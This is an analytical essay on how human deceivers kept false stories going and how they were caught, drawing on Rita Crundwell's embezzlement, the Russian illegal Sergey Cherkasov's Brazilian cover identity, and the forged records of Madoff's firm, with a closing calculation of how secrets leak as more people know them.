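Federal prosecutors described a simple method. In December 1990 she opened a bank account in the city's name, adding the initials RSCDA to make it look like a fund for sewer works. Only she could sign for it. She moved money from the city's various funds into a genuine city account, then wrote cheques on that account payable to "Treasurer" and paid them into the RSCDA account. To justify the cheques, she forged invoices from the State of Illinois. She spent the money on herself, mainly on breeding horses. When the city ran short, she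 blamed the state for paying late.

After Crundwell had set this up, each theft needed little invention. She could use a similar invoice and cheque each time, and the excuse about late payments to answer most questions about the budget. Bernard Madoff's investment firm also relied on production routines, but it needed several employees to run them, whereas Crundwell worked alone. Prosecutors said she stole more than $53 million, or about $2.5 million a year.

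The bank mailed statements for the hidden account to the city. Crundwell collected the mail herself, and when she was away she asked a relative or a colleague to put hers aside. This routine covered mail that arrived in her absence, but it did not stop someone from asking the bank for a statement.

In the autumn of 2011 Crundwell took a long leave, and the city clerk, Kathe Swanson, covered some of her work. Swanson asked the bank for the city's statements, and one was for an account she had never heard of. This was an independent check, which compares the story with a source that the deceiver does not control. Swanson took the statement to the mayor, who called the FBI.

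Crundwell then came back and kept stealing for months. She would have noticed nothing in her routine to suggest that anyone had seen the account. The post still arrived, the cheques still cleared, and the mayor and the clerk kept quiet while the FBI investigated. Agents arrested her in April 2012, and the following February a judge sentenced her to 19 years and seven months in prison.

She lasted far longer than most. In 2012 the CERT Insider Threat Center at Carnegie Mellon University, working with the US Secret Service, published a study of 80 frauds against American financial firms, 67 of them by insiders. On average, the insiders had worked for their employers for more than five years before they started stealing, and about 32 months passed between the start of a fraud and its detection. Workplace fraud in general typically lasts about a year. The study's average may be higher partly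 because a few very long cases can pull up an average, and because frauds serious enough to reach federal investigators probably last longer than most.

Few of the insiders used sophisticated technical methods. The researchers also found that those who took a "low and slow" approach, stealing modest sums over a long time, did more damage and escaped detection for longer. Small thefts plausibly attract less attention, but the comparison also partly guarantees this result. A fraud stopped in its second month can't be counted as a slow one, and a thief who takes the same amount every month does more damage the longer he lasts. Crundwell fits the pattern only in part, because she started with much smaller sums but by the end was taking millions of dollars a year from a small town.

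Bank regulators in the United States have long advised banks to make employees in sensitive posts take two consecutive weeks' leave each year while somebody else does their work. This advice is aimed at people like Crundwell, whose routines need daily attention. It would have done little against Montes, because a colleague could have worked at her desk for a year and found only an analyst's work.

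## Written cover biographies and genuine documents: the Cherkasov case

Montes and Crundwell lived under their own names and could answer questions about their schooldays truthfully, but Sergey Cherkasov had to answer them as Victor Muller Ferreira, a Brazilian who never existed. Cherkasov, who comes from Kaliningrad in Russia, first entered Brazil in June 2010, aged 24. He used the Ferreira identity until Brazilian police arrested him in April 2022.

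The fullest account of how he did it is an FBI agent's affidavit from March 2023, in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Sergey Vladimirovich Cherkasov*. Its purpose was to support criminal charges, so it gives only the prosecution's side, and no American court has tried the case. But much of it rests on Brazilian records and on files Cherkasov was carrying when police arrested him.

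### The birth certificate

A Brazilian registry issued Ferreira's birth certificate in October 2009, nearly eight months before Cherkasov first arrived in the country. It gave a birth date of 4 April 1989, which made Cherkasov three and a half years younger than he was, and listed a real Brazilian woman as the mother. Investigators never found the father, and the hospital that Cherkasov gave as his birthplace no longer exists, so nobody could ask it for records.

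Because the cover biography named a real woman as the mother, a clerk who looked her up would find her, but she also had relatives who could contradict the story. Investigators interviewed one who had known her well and had never heard of her having a child. Her death certificate listed no children.

The FBI agent puts her death in 2010. A 2025 New York Times investigation by Michael Schwirtz and Jane Bradley, reprinted in the NZ Herald, puts it four years after the supposed birth, around 1993. The affidavit refers to a death certificate issued in March 2010, so somebody may have mistaken the date of a later copy for the date of death. If the FBI is right, she was still alive when the registry issued the birth certificate, and asking her about the birth could have ended the scheme.

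It isn't clear how a person who didn't exist got a genuine birth certificate. Schwirtz and Bradley point to a Brazilian exception for rural births, under which two witnesses can stand in for a hospital or doctor. That doesn't obviously fit Ferreira, who was supposed to have been born in a hospital in Rio de Janeiro. NDTV's *Russian spy agency might have planted Brazilian birth records 30 years ago* relays a later New York Times report that forensic examiners found no sign of tampering in the old registers containing such births, and that investigators suspect Soviet operatives planted the entries during the Cold War. If so, somebody put Ferreira's birth record in a public archive some twenty years before anyone used it. Nobody has proved this, and it can't explain any entries made after the Soviet Union ended in 1991.

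The certificate made the other papers easy to get, because each office could rely on what an earlier one had accepted. Cherkasov obtained Brazilian identity documents in September 2010 and then a passport. He also had a voter registration card and a certificate of completed military service, and NZ Herald reports that all of these were genuine. The weak item was a driving licence in Ferreira's name, which had another man's photograph and a signature that didn't match the passport. Nobody seems to have compared the licence with the passport before Cherkasov's arrest.

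These papers were external records, which stored part of the story outside Cherkasov's head. An official who wanted Ferreira's date of birth would read it off the passport. The papers held up for a while even after the CIA gave the Brazilian police Cherkasov's real name in April 2022. The police watched him at a São Paulo hotel for several days before they could get a warrant, and under questioning he confidently insisted that he was Brazilian. "There was no link between him and great Mother Russia," one investigator said.

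### The written legend

Cherkasov had a written legend in Portuguese on a hard drive for questions that official papers do little to answer, such as a girlfriend asking about his childhood. The FBI counted five pages. Bellingcat's *The Brazilian Candidate* (2022) describes the version published by the AIVD, the Dutch intelligence service, as four pages long. The layout may account for the difference.

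The document lists his supposed parents' names, nationalities and birthplaces, his father's address and the location of his mother's grave. Much of the rest is the kind of detail people share in casual conversation.

| In the legend | What it explains | Who could contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Other children mocked his accent and German looks and called him "gringo" | His appearance, his accent and his lack of childhood friends | Schoolmates, if anyone could find them |
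| He spent most of his time with an aunt, who showed him family photographs | How he knew about his family | Nobody, since the aunt had died |
| He had forgotten his Portuguese when he came to Rio in August 2010 | Why a Brazilian had to learn the language as an adult | Nobody |
| He found his father hard to live with and moved to Brasília | Why nobody ever met his father | The father, whom investigators never found |
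| The port near his home smelled of fish | Why he avoided seafood | Nobody |

Most of these details explain something a listener might otherwise find odd. Cherkasov couldn't make himself look or sound like a man who had grown up in Rio, so in his legend, people had already noticed this when he was a child. If a colleague remarked on his accent, he could say he had heard that all his life.

The details also lead into one another. The teasing left him with few friends, so he spent his time with the aunt, who later gave him the address that led him to his father. People generally find a chain like this easier to remember than a list, because each part reminds them of the next. Cherkasov also wrote that he loved watching cars cross the bridge from Rio to Niterói but hated the smell from the port, and that this was probably why he couldn't stand fish. If he remembered the bridge, he could recall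 the port and then the fish. Research on liars' statements suggests that a false account without such sensory detail can sound thin.

Claiming that he couldn't stand fish did mean, however, that he had to avoid eating it in front of anyone he had told. Perhaps he really did dislike it.

The legend isn't much to learn. At 400 words a page, its five pages come to about 2,000 words. An actor playing Hamlet memorises several times as much, and has to do it word for word, while Cherkasov only needed the gist. He would seldom have needed most of it in any one conversation, since few people who ask where someone is from want that much detail.

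The FBI agent inferred, from training and experience, that Cherkasov used the document to memorise his cover biography. That is plausible, but nobody saw him rehearse. He might also have written it for his superiors to approve, or kept it to consult before an interview. It was probably some years old by 2022, because in it he is still in touch with his father over the internet, and by 2022 the father was supposed to have been dead for more than two years.

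### A biography that came true

The most recent events in the legend were close to the truth. Ferreira arrives in Rio in August 2010 to meet his father and sort out his citizenship. Cherkasov actually arrived that June and got his first Brazilian papers in September. From about then on, he could fill Ferreira's life with things he had done himself. By the spring of 2022, these covered some 12 of Ferreira's 33 years.

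Cherkasov studied political science at Trinity College Dublin from 2014 to 2018 and then took a master's degree at Johns Hopkins University's school of international studies in Washington. Bellingcat found his cover name, Ferreira, in the 2020 graduation programme, and a recent graduate confirmed that he had studied there. He had hundreds of Facebook friends from Brazil and both universities. He also ran a blog with conventional pro-Western views, in which he called Putin a "cancer".

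One of Cherkasov's professors wrote him a reference for an internship at the International Criminal Court in The Hague. The professor had really taught him, so anyone who phoned to check would have heard an honest man vouch for Ferreira. Honest witnesses like him had no cover story to memorise, and Cherkasov gained more of them every year.

Official approvals built up in the same way. Cherkasov got an American tourist visa in late 2017 and used it for a four-day visit that December. The following May he applied for a student visa. In a draft message to his handlers, he reported that the embassy official had looked at the earlier visa and another certificate, asked a few questions and approved him with a smile. He thought getting the tourist visa first had been decisive. We only have his word for this, but it makes sense that an official would feel safer approving someone a colleague had already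 approved.

Cherkasov paid Johns Hopkins more than $119,500 for tuition, housing and other costs, and the FBI agent concludes from his messages that Russian intelligence supplied money for his studies. He also had a team supporting him. When Johns Hopkins accepted him, he drafted a message calling this a victory that "belongs to all of us".

His employment history was less solid. In March 2017 a man who had once owned a travel agency in Brazil, and whose CV included work at the Russian consulate there, wrote Ferreira a reference for a Canadian university. He wrote that Ferreira had been his travel consultant since May 2014, though Ferreira was also an undergraduate in Dublin for most of that time. An online profile that Bellingcat found put the travel job before his degree. Perhaps he worked remotely or in the holidays, but anyone who saw both documents would have had reason to question the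 dates.

Cherkasov's invented father came up again in December 2019, when someone with the initials M.S. emailed Cherkasov that his father had died and asked him to come to the Philippines. The sender had created the email account minutes earlier. Cherkasov replied that he and his father had never been close but that the news "fell hard on me". In January he flew to Manila, where he sent M.S. the names of people he had met on a university trip to Israel. The FBI agent believes that M.S. was his handler.

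In March 2022, when Cherkasov and his handlers were discussing where to meet a courier, he suggested the Philippines again, on the pretext of looking for the destroyed grave of Ferreira's father. The father was originally part of the cover story to explain why Ferreira had no family around him, and reusing him meant that Cherkasov did not have to invent a new reason to travel.

Cherkasov was still improving his paperwork that spring. He was buying an apartment to get the proof of residence he needed for Portuguese citizenship. He had also befriended a woman whose job included authenticating signatures and documents. After more than thirty meetings and a gift of a $400 necklace, she had authenticated the father's documents and helped him get new birth certificates. He told his handlers that she was religious and liked helping people, and from his account she seems to have thought she was doing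 a friend a favour.

### How the identity failed

Cherkasov contradicted his cover story even though he had it in writing. In an admission essay for Johns Hopkins, he wrote that he had lost his parents in early childhood and wanted to escape the fate of most Brazilian orphans. But his father was alive in the written story, and two years after writing the essay, Cherkasov accepted condolences for his father's death.

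The FBI agent thinks Cherkasov made up the orphan story to win sympathy. If so, having a complete written biography didn't keep his story consistent, because he departed from it when a sadder one suited the occasion. Johns Hopkins offered him a place but no financial aid. The admissions staff had never seen the biography, so they couldn't notice the contradiction, which seems to have come to light only after police had the hard drive.

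Investigators then used the notes as evidence. The hard drive that held Cherkasov's legend also held his message about the student visa, in which he asked whether his hotel could serve him what the FBI agent takes to be borscht, the Russian beetroot soup he had been dreaming of all year. On one of his three thumb drives, investigators found draft messages with a map and photographs of places near São Paulo where he had hidden communications equipment. An Uber receipt showed that he had been at the start of the trail. The authorities recovered the equipment from the hiding places.

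Rocha said he wrote nothing down, but he had a mostly true biography to rely on. Someone with an invented childhood has more reason to keep notes, though he could destroy them once he knew the story well. It's hard to see why Cherkasov still needed his on a journey to The Hague, after nearly twelve years as Ferreira. The FBI agent points out that illegals avoid travelling with secret communications equipment in case somebody seizes it. Cherkasov had hidden his equipment, but he carried the messages that showed where it was.

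He was also careless with a romantic partner he had been close to since at least 2014. In September 2021 he emailed this person the results of medical tests from a clinic in Kaliningrad, in Russian and under his real name. He later wrote from prison that an intelligence organisation was backing him and that nobody would serve fifteen years "for a fake passport". Some of this was joking, and he had reason to boast to someone he hoped would join him in Russia, but the FBI agent could still quote it as evidence that he was a Russian officer.

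Other illegals have told their families much less. Some of the ten Russian agents arrested in the United States in 2010 had hidden their identities even from their own children, according to Eckel in *Brazil Orders Russian Man Who Spent Years As 'Deep-Cover' Agent in US*. Keeping a secret from a child at home must be harder than keeping it from a university. But a child who believes the family story will repeat it sincerely to teachers and neighbours, as Cherkasov's professor repeated Cherkasov's story in a reference.

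A legend also requires someone to hide the officer's real past. Bellingcat found that Cherkasov's details seemed to have disappeared from current Russian databases, as often happens with security officers. But its researchers had downloaded leaked copies years earlier, and these still included his train journeys from when he was about twenty and his flights within Russia in 2015, during his first summer as a Trinity student. A 2008 photograph with his real name on it was also still on a Russian social network.

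None of this shows who first suspected him. The AIVD said in its statement that its report to the Dutch immigration service led to his being turned away in April 2022, but it did not explain how it had identified him. The relatives and the devices became important only after an intelligence service had identified him.

Russia itself eventually abandoned the legend. The Brazilians sent his fingerprints to the Russian consulate in São Paulo, which confirmed in May 2022 that he was Sergey Cherkasov, a Russian citizen. Russia then requested his extradition, saying he was wanted for drug trafficking. The FBI agent believes this was another false story, meant to get him home. Brazilian prosecutors replied that if he really was a drug dealer, he should stay in prison longer while the police investigated.

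### Adults with no earlier trace

After the Cherkasov case, Brazil's federal police looked for other people who had genuine birth certificates but no sign of having lived in Brazil as children. They called these people "ghosts", and searched millions of birth records, passports, driving licences and other files for adults who had suddenly begun collecting identity documents. They had to do much of the work by hand because many Brazilian databases don't connect easily. NZ Herald reports that they had found at least nine Russian officers by May 2025.

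Schwirtz, one of the two New York Times reporters interviewed in Rogin and Zahn's *How Russia used Brazil as a spy factory for global espionage*, said the programme was meant to "launder the identities", so that anyone who looked into an officer's background would find only a Brazilian. Most of the officers went to Brazil to establish Brazilian identities before moving on to other countries, not to spy on Brazil itself.

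Artem Shmyrev, who lived in Rio as Gerhard Daniel Campos Wittich, probably had the most convincing cover of the nine. Wittich was supposedly born in 1986, but there was no trace of him before 2015. Shmyrev explained his slight accent by saying he had grown up in Austria. His 3D printing company was a real business, with a national television network among its clients, and his Brazilian girlfriend suspected nothing. Friends noticed that he hated having his photograph taken and seemed to have more money than the company could earn, but they saw this as important only after he had gone.

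Another officer, Aleksandr Utekhin, put much less into his cover than Shmyrev, who could talk about his work because he did it. Utekhin posed as a jeweller called Eric Lopes and paid for a slot on a television programme about successful entrepreneurs, then refused to appear on camera. The employee he sent instead knew so little about the business that he had to keep telling her what to say. When the police went to his shops, they found no sign of him or his gemstones, so he apparently had very little business to talk about.

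Shmyrev's solid company couldn't protect him from a search of birth records. His supposed mother was dead and had never had a child by that name, and the police couldn't find his father, just as with Ferreira. Russian intelligence had reused the same method, so once the Brazilian police understood one case, they could search systematically for other people whose records had the same gap. Exposing Romand depended on an acquaintance happening to look for him in a staff directory.

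Some Russian illegals in Brazil may not have had this weakness. The police searched for adults with no earlier trace, so they might have missed an officer who had forged school records or had taken over the identity of a real child.

Shmyrev left Brazil days before the police worked out who he was. He had a return ticket but never used it. He left behind $12,000 in cash and several devices. From the devices, the police recovered his complaints to his Russian wife, also an intelligence officer, about how little he was achieving. Most of the other officers had also left. In late 2024 Brazil circulated the officers' photographs and fingerprints through Interpol to 196 countries, so the fingerprints could identify them even if Russia gave them new names and papers.

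### Cherkasov's status in 2026

Cherkasov is still in a federal prison in Brasília, according to Veja's *O espião russo que pode ser trocado por atleta brasileira presa*, published on December 1, 2026. A Brazilian court sentenced him to fifteen years for document fraud, but the sentence is now five. Meduza's *Russia wants a suspected spy back from Brazil* (2026) adds that the authorities failed to prove he had spied on Brazilian institutions or companies, and that Brazil refused an American request to extradite him.

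In July 2026 the Brazilian government ordered Cherkasov's expulsion and banned him from returning for 30 years. Veja's *Espião russo relata assédio do PCC em prisão brasileira e pede isolamento* explains that the order takes effect only when he finishes his sentence or a court allows him to leave earlier. The US State Department objected to the expulsion because he could then go back to Russia.

Meduza, citing Bloomberg, reports that Russia is negotiating to exchange Cherkasov for Letícia Villar, a former Brazilian beach soccer player. She is serving five years and two months in a Russian penal colony because border guards found about six grams of hashish in her luggage. The two governments had not confirmed a deal by December 1. Cherkasov denies the accusations against him.

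## Manufactured records: how Madoff's false accounts were produced

Bernard Madoff's false story, unlike Cherkasov's five-page legend, was too long for anyone to memorise. At the end of 2007, Madoff's New York firm had about 4,900 active client accounts, which supposedly held some $74 billion in investments. If each account received one statement a month, the firm had to produce nearly 60,000 a year, listing the dates, quantities and prices of trades.

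The trades Madoff reported to his clients never took place. He was running a Ponzi scheme, a fraud in which the operator pays existing investors with newer investors' money and calls it profit. The scheme lasted until December 2008, when clients were asking for more cash than he had left. He pleaded guilty the following March, and a judge sentenced him to 150 years in prison.

*Expert Report of Bruce G. Dubinsky* (Dubinsky, 2024), filed in court in January 2026, gives the fullest account of how the firm kept its false records consistent. Dubinsky is a forensic accountant hired by lawyers for the trustee who is liquidating the firm. To see what the firm's programs did, he used an IBM computer of the type the firm had owned, with its software restored from backup tapes. He was working for one side in a lawsuit, but many of his findings come from arithmetic on the firm's own papers, and former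 employees confirmed the main findings under oath.

These employees did most of the work:

| Person | Part in the fraud |
|---|---|
| David Kugel | Looked up past prices that would have produced a given profit |
| Annette Bongiorno | Managed hundreds of older accounts and supervised the clerks who typed in trades |
| Frank DiPascali | Ran the larger group of accounts from the 1990s and lied to clients on the telephone |
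| Joann Crupi | Made up statements for some accounts and tracked the cash in the bank |
| Jerome O'Hara and George Perez | Wrote the programs that produced false records |
| Daniel Bonventre | Ran the back office and oversaw the firm's ledger |
| Eric Lipkin | Falsified statements and wrote letters confirming clients' balances |

Kugel, DiPascali and Lipkin pleaded guilty. The other five stood trial, saying that Madoff had duped them, and were convicted in March 2014.

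Crupi's daily report to Madoff on the bank account was unusual because it had to be accurate. The firm could invent the investments on clients' statements, but it needed real money to pay withdrawals.

### Working backwards from the profit

Until the early 1990s, Madoff told most clients he used convertible arbitrage. A convertible security is a bond or preferred share that its owner can exchange for a set number of the company's ordinary shares. If it is cheap compared with those shares, a trader can buy it, sell borrowed ordinary shares at the same time, and profit from the difference.

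Madoff's staff chose the profit before the trade. Kugel testified that about once a week they gave him a sum of money, a number of weeks and a monthly return, and he searched past prices for a trade that would have earned that return. The staff kept candidate trades on about 1,100 index cards, each listing a security, its conversion rate and the dates on which the trade would work. A clerk did the rest of the calculation on an adding machine, following a handwritten guide headed "Doing set ups".

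Dubinsky found the adding-machine tape for a trade listed on the August 1983 statement of the client Miscork Corp #2 Retirement Plan. The plan had supposedly bought convertible preferred shares in Flagship Banks and sold the ordinary shares.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the preferred shares | 5,028 × $38.50 | $193,578.00 |
| Profit wanted | 2.5% a month for six weeks | $7,259.18 |
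| Ordinary shares to sell | 5,028 × about 1.29 | 6,487 |
| Sale price needed | (cost + profit wanted) ÷ 6,487 | $30.96 |
| Sales | 4,250 × $31.00 and 2,237 × $30.875 | $200,817.38 |
| Cash for a leftover fraction of a share | | $19.45 |
| Profit on the statement | $200,836.83 − $193,578.00 | $7,258.83 |

The guide used eighths of a dollar, the steps in which share prices then moved, so a price of $30.96 would have looked wrong. The clerk therefore split the shares between the nearest eighth above and the nearest eighth below, in proportions that gave almost exactly the right average price. Rounding the larger lot to 4,250 shares seems to account for the missing 35 cents.

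After that, nobody had to remember the trade. The client could read the details on the statement, and anyone who had to answer a question about the trade could find the same details in the firm's ledger.

Leins and colleagues found that ordinary liars tend to take something that really happened and change its date. Kugel's method was similar, attaching real past prices to a client who hadn't traded at the time. The firm did this better for ordinary shares than for convertibles. Of the 2,223 sales of ordinary shares that Dubinsky could test, 9% were at prices outside the day's real range, compared with 76% of the 582 prices he tested for convertibles. Perhaps the staff took more care over prices that a client could find in a newspaper, or perhaps convertibles traded so rarely that there was often no suitable price to copy.

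By the 1980s the firm was moving this work onto computers. A clerk typed in a security, dates and price limits, and the program listed the returns those inputs could produce. The clerk picked a return and the accounts to receive it. The computer then produced the trade confirmations, the firm's internal list of trades and the client ledgers, and the statements came from the ledgers.

### When the fraud began

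Madoff said in his guilty plea that, to the best of his recollection, the fraud began in the early 1990s. Kugel, who joined the firm in 1970, said in his plea that he had helped create fake, backdated trades from the early 1970s. Dubinsky also dates the fraud to at least the 1970s, and says his opinion doesn't depend on Kugel's testimony.

The Flagship tape is hard to reconcile with Madoff's date, because an honest trader in 1983 could not choose his profit first and then work out the sale price. Dubinsky also compared convertible trades from sample months between 1979 and 1992 with market records. In 407 of 432 cases, the firm's clients had supposedly traded more of a security than the whole market did that day. In 41% of cases, the market had recorded no trades in the security that day.

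One client's ledger showed a Macmillan bond bought on January 9, 1985, at a price of 138. The bond did not trade on the New York Stock Exchange that day. Because bonds often trade away from an exchange, where daily records would miss them, Dubinsky also checked a monthly guide that included such trades. The guide put the bond's lowest price that January at 141.5, so the client couldn't have bought it off the exchange for 138 either.

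DiPascali is less helpful for dating the fraud because his accounts conflict. When he pleaded guilty in 2009, he said he had learned of the fraud in the late 1980s or early 1990s. At the 2013 trial, according to Carrier Management, he said he could tell the trades were fake as soon as he joined the firm after high school in 1975. He was hoping for a lighter sentence, and defence lawyers called him a liar.

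Madoff is also a poor witness, since he claimed to have acted alone. Dubinsky's market tests go back to November 1978 and provide good documentary evidence that the fraud was running by then and lasted at least thirty years. For the early 1970s we depend mainly on Kugel. He was testifying for the prosecution, but he had no obvious reason to add years to his own crime.

### One basket for thousands of accounts

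In the 1990s Madoff moved most clients to a new strategy, which he called split-strike conversion. He claimed to buy a basket of large American companies' shares from the S&P 100 index, along with options that limited losses, and to sell other options that capped gains. He told clients that opportunities in convertible arbitrage had decreased, although companies were issuing more convertibles than before. The new strategy made the records easier to fake, because staff could make up one basket and copy it into every account.

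The trustee's first investigator, Joseph Looby, described the copying in a 2009 court declaration reported by American Banker. Clerks typed a basket into the computer once, and what Looby called "essentially a mail merge program" copied it into the chosen accounts in proportion to their size. If a basket cost $400,000 and a client had $800,000 available, the client received two. The staff chose the prices after the market closed and used a spreadsheet to check that the returns were neither too high nor too low.

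Copying also protected the firm when clients compared statements, because they would generally find the same companies at the same prices, in different quantities.

The firm produced the false accounts on a separate computer known as House 17, which only DiPascali and a small group could use. The firm's real trading business had its own machine, House 5, connected to exchanges and clearing firms. House 17 was not connected to any exchange and received market data from House 5 by tape or file transfer. Much of its software dated from the late 1970s and early 1980s and seems to have come from the real business.

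The programs made the fraud less dependent on the people who had written them. In 2006, according to the criminal and civil complaints, O'Hara and Perez told Madoff they would no longer produce false records. O'Hara's notes allegedly included the line "I won't lie any longer." The two men then asked for a 25% raise and a bonus of about $60,000. DiPascali got them to modify the programs so that other employees could produce the reports.

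However, identical baskets couldn't give each client a different profit. Madoff usually decided what an account should earn in a year, and some accounts fell short. In December of several years, the staff corrected this with extra option trades, using a file called B.SCHUPT, after a Yiddish word for "push". In December 2003 they adjusted 29 accounts this way. One had earned an annualised 9.63% by November, against a target of 18%. The staff gave it options that had supposedly cost $6,045 and sold for $21,105, which raised its return for the year to 17.73%.

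### Records made for outsiders

Clients saw only the totals, but an auditor might ask how the firm had bought a million shares. Large investors usually divide such a purchase into many small orders to avoid moving the price, and each order leaves a record. Madoff's firm had a total and an average price but had placed no orders.

The programmers filled this gap with a random order generator. It used the share count and average price on the statements to split each purchase into orders of random sizes, for example between 500 and 10,000 shares, with prices that varied by a few cents. Dubinsky gives the example of 1,039,261 Abbott Laboratories shares at an average of $48.41, which would come to roughly 200 orders at those sizes. A May 2008 email contained a request for about 600,000 random orders covering the previous 16 months.

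When Dubinsky ran the program on the firm's own input, it produced different individual orders from those in the firm's files, but the same total and average. The orders would therefore always match the statements, but not necessarily an earlier set generated for the same purchase. To give an auditor the same records twice, the staff needed to have kept the first printout.

The firm also had to say who had sold it the shares. For every trade from November 1978 to December 2008, its own records listed a single invented counterparty (the other side of a trade). The name was National Bank of North America until 1983, National Westminster Bank until 1987, and then "Clearing Banks". From the 1990s, the computer accepted no other name. Using one counterparty saved the clerks from tracking thousands of buyers and sellers, but no real firm of that size would trade with only one partner, because it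 could lose everything if that partner failed.

The programmers therefore gave auditors a different answer. Finextra's *Madoff programmers generated thousands of random trade documents to dupe auditors* reports that Richard Dietrich, an IBM technician, told the jury that their programs could assign random international banks to the fake trades. Another program added random times within London trading hours. The two versions contradicted each other, like Romand's claims to be a student and a senior researcher, so the deception was safe only as long as nobody saw both.

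Auditors could also ask where the shares were. The Depository Trust Company (DTC) keeps the electronic record of which brokers hold which American securities. DiPascali testified that Bonventre and O'Hara spent months making fake copies of its reports, Lincoln Daily News reported. Madoff insisted that the paper match, and DiPascali remembered him holding a real report and a forgery up to the sunlight and saying how good the forgery was. Dubinsky found a genuine report from July 1996 that was apparently their model, with handwritten notes about how hard it was to get the type size right.

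The staff also typed more than 160 imitations of DTC computer screens. One showed the firm holding 8,550,017 AT&T shares on the afternoon of November 30, 2006, but the file's metadata shows that somebody created it on December 19. Two others, for different government securities, had timestamps identical to the second, although nobody could have printed both at once.

Some forgeries looked too new. When the accounting firm KPMG arrived for an unexpected audit, DiPascali asked O'Hara for a report that didn't exist. He testified that he later found O'Hara, Perez and Crupi throwing the pages around "like a medicine ball" to make them look worn. The paper was still hot from the printer, so they put it in a refrigerator.

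### Rewriting old statements

In 1992 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment markets, investigated a firm called Avellino & Bienes. The firm had collected money from the public without registering, typically promising returns of 13% to 18%, and invested it with Madoff. DiPascali testified that Madoff swore and threw himself around the office when he heard about the investigation.

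In June 1992 Avellino & Bienes owed its investors about $399.8 million. Its accounts at Madoff's firm showed about $364 million, and its partners said it never had more than $6 million in the bank. That left at least $29.8 million missing, even if everything on Madoff's statements had been real.

Madoff's staff added an account with a false trading history going back to November 1989 and gains of about $65.9 million. This covered the gap with some $36 million to spare, so in July the partners could tell the SEC under oath that they had a comfortable cushion.

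According to DiPascali, the old statements also didn't fit the strategy that Avellino & Bienes had described to its investors. Madoff ordered his staff to redo at least three years of records. Prosecutors showed the jury Bongiorno's handwritten notes. In one, she asked for a money transfer to be changed to a General Motors dividend because that would look less suspicious. Carrier Management adds that the staff chose trades in well-known companies such as Ford and Intel for the same reason.

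They missed the account number. The firm generally numbered accounts in the order it opened them, and the new one, 1A0053, fell between 1A0052, opened in May 1992, and 1A0054, opened that September. It couldn't have been trading in 1989. The transaction numbers on its statement were also out of order. Anyone comparing it with neighbouring accounts might have noticed, but the SEC gave Madoff's own firm only a brief examination.

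Madoff's staff also created false records to fix smaller problems. In 1995 a lawyer handling the estate of Jacques Amsellem, a client since the 1970s, asked for the account balances. DiPascali testified that Amsellem's account had made more money than Madoff intended, so Crupi and Bongiorno created another account with enough losses to cancel the excess.

Eventually a program called STMTPro made such changes routine. It loaded an old month's statement from tape, let the operator change any line, and printed the new version. In late April 2004 the staff repeatedly revised one account's records for December 2003. The April 27 version included $31,408.86 in interest charges. By April 29 the staff had removed the charges, and on April 30 they added 3,850 shares in a money market fund.

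The firm could rewrite its own copies of statements, but not the copies clients already held. Dubinsky counted 14,749 trades between 1995 and 2008, in 893 accounts, that appeared on statements for later months than their supposed trade dates. A statement for March 1998, for instance, included trades dated as far back as April 1997. A client who had kept the earlier statements could have checked them and found many of those trades missing.

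### Errors the records contained

Dubinsky found thousands of trades that could not have happened as the firm described them. Between January 2000 and November 2008, the firm's statements for more than 5,500 accounts listed 99,972 share trades and 34,501 option trades at prices outside the day's real range. Over the same period, more than 3,700 accounts had trades recorded as settling on weekends or holidays when the markets were closed, including June 11, 2004, the day of Ronald Reagan's funeral.

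The totals exaggerate how often the staff made mistakes. The 99,972 share trades came from 496 entries, each copied into about 200 accounts on average. The statements showed 7,464 settlements on Saturday, January 8, 2000, two in each of 3,732 accounts. These made up 96% of all the weekend settlements Dubinsky found. Somebody probably typed one wrong date. Because the computer copied the mistake too, clients who compared their statements would still have found that they agreed.

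The prices were also too good, because the staff chose them with hindsight. In the false accounts, 83% of shares bought were priced below the day's average and 72% of shares sold were priced above it, compared with 51% and 48% for the firm's real traders. Average returns were roughly 10% to 20% a year from 1996 to 2008, without a loss, while the S&P 100's annual results ranged from a 37% loss to a 31% gain.

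Comparing the firm's records with those of outside parties reveals much larger discrepancies. The Exxon Mobil figures below are Looby's, as American Banker reported them, and the others are Dubinsky's.

| Item | In Madoff's false records | In outside records |
|---|---|---|
| One series of S&P 100 call options, October 31, 2005 | 658,342 contracts | 20 held |
| Exxon Mobil shares bought on October 16, 2002 | 17.8 million | About 13.6 million traded in the whole market |
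| AT&T shares, November 30, 2006 | 8,550,017 | 4,378 held |
| Dividends received, 1998–2008 | About $4.3 billion | No matching payment into the bank account |

The false records were also sometimes inconsistent with each other. In June 1980 a client's statement showed a purchase of 761 preferred shares in the insurer Aetna, while the trade confirmation recorded a sale. The clerk had apparently written the confirmation as if the firm were selling its own shares to the client, though under its agreements with clients it acted as their agent. Statements in 2008 still used a name for a Fidelity fund that Fidelity had dropped in August 2005.

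But these were mostly mistakes that a clerk could have corrected, and the programs left fewer chances to make them. The firm's records agreed with one another far better than with outside records, because its staff could make or alter nearly all of them. They could print records of as many options as they needed, but the real clearing house had only 20 on file.

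## Compartments: limiting who knows, and separating two lives in one mind

Madoff needed helpers to make his false records. He kept these helpers on a separate floor from most of the firm, but any of them could have gone to the police. Deceivers who work with others can reduce this risk with a compartment, a boundary that keeps some knowledge from some people. Spies also use the word for keeping their secret and ordinary lives separate in their own minds, so that a spy can joke with colleagues at lunch without thinking about the file he copied that morning.

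We can work out fairly easily how much safer a secret is when fewer people know it, but our evidence about compartments inside a person's head comes largely from what spies have said about themselves.

### The arithmetic of shared secrets

Suppose each person who knows a secret has the same small probability q of exposing it in a given year, by confessing, boasting, selling it or leaving a letter in a drawer. One person keeps the secret for a year with probability 1 − q. For N people to keep it for T years, this has to happen N × T times, so the secret survives with probability (1 − q)^(NT). The table uses a q of 1%, which is made up for illustration.

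| People who know | Survives 10 years | Survives 20 years | Survives 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 82% | 67% |
| 2 | 82% | 67% | 45% |
| 5 | 61% | 37% | 13% |
| 20 | 13% | 2% | under 0.1% |

The risk of exposure depends only on the number of people who know multiplied by the number of years they know, so twenty people who know for two years create the same risk as two people who know for twenty. If each person has a 1% chance of exposing the secret each year, the total chance of exposure reaches 50% after 69 person-years.

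N also tends to grow, because people who retire or change jobs still know the secret. If an intelligence service gives a spy a new handler every four years, ten people will know his name after forty years. They will have kept it secret for a total of 220 person-years, and the chance that none of them has exposed him is 11%. With a single handler throughout, the chance would be 67%.

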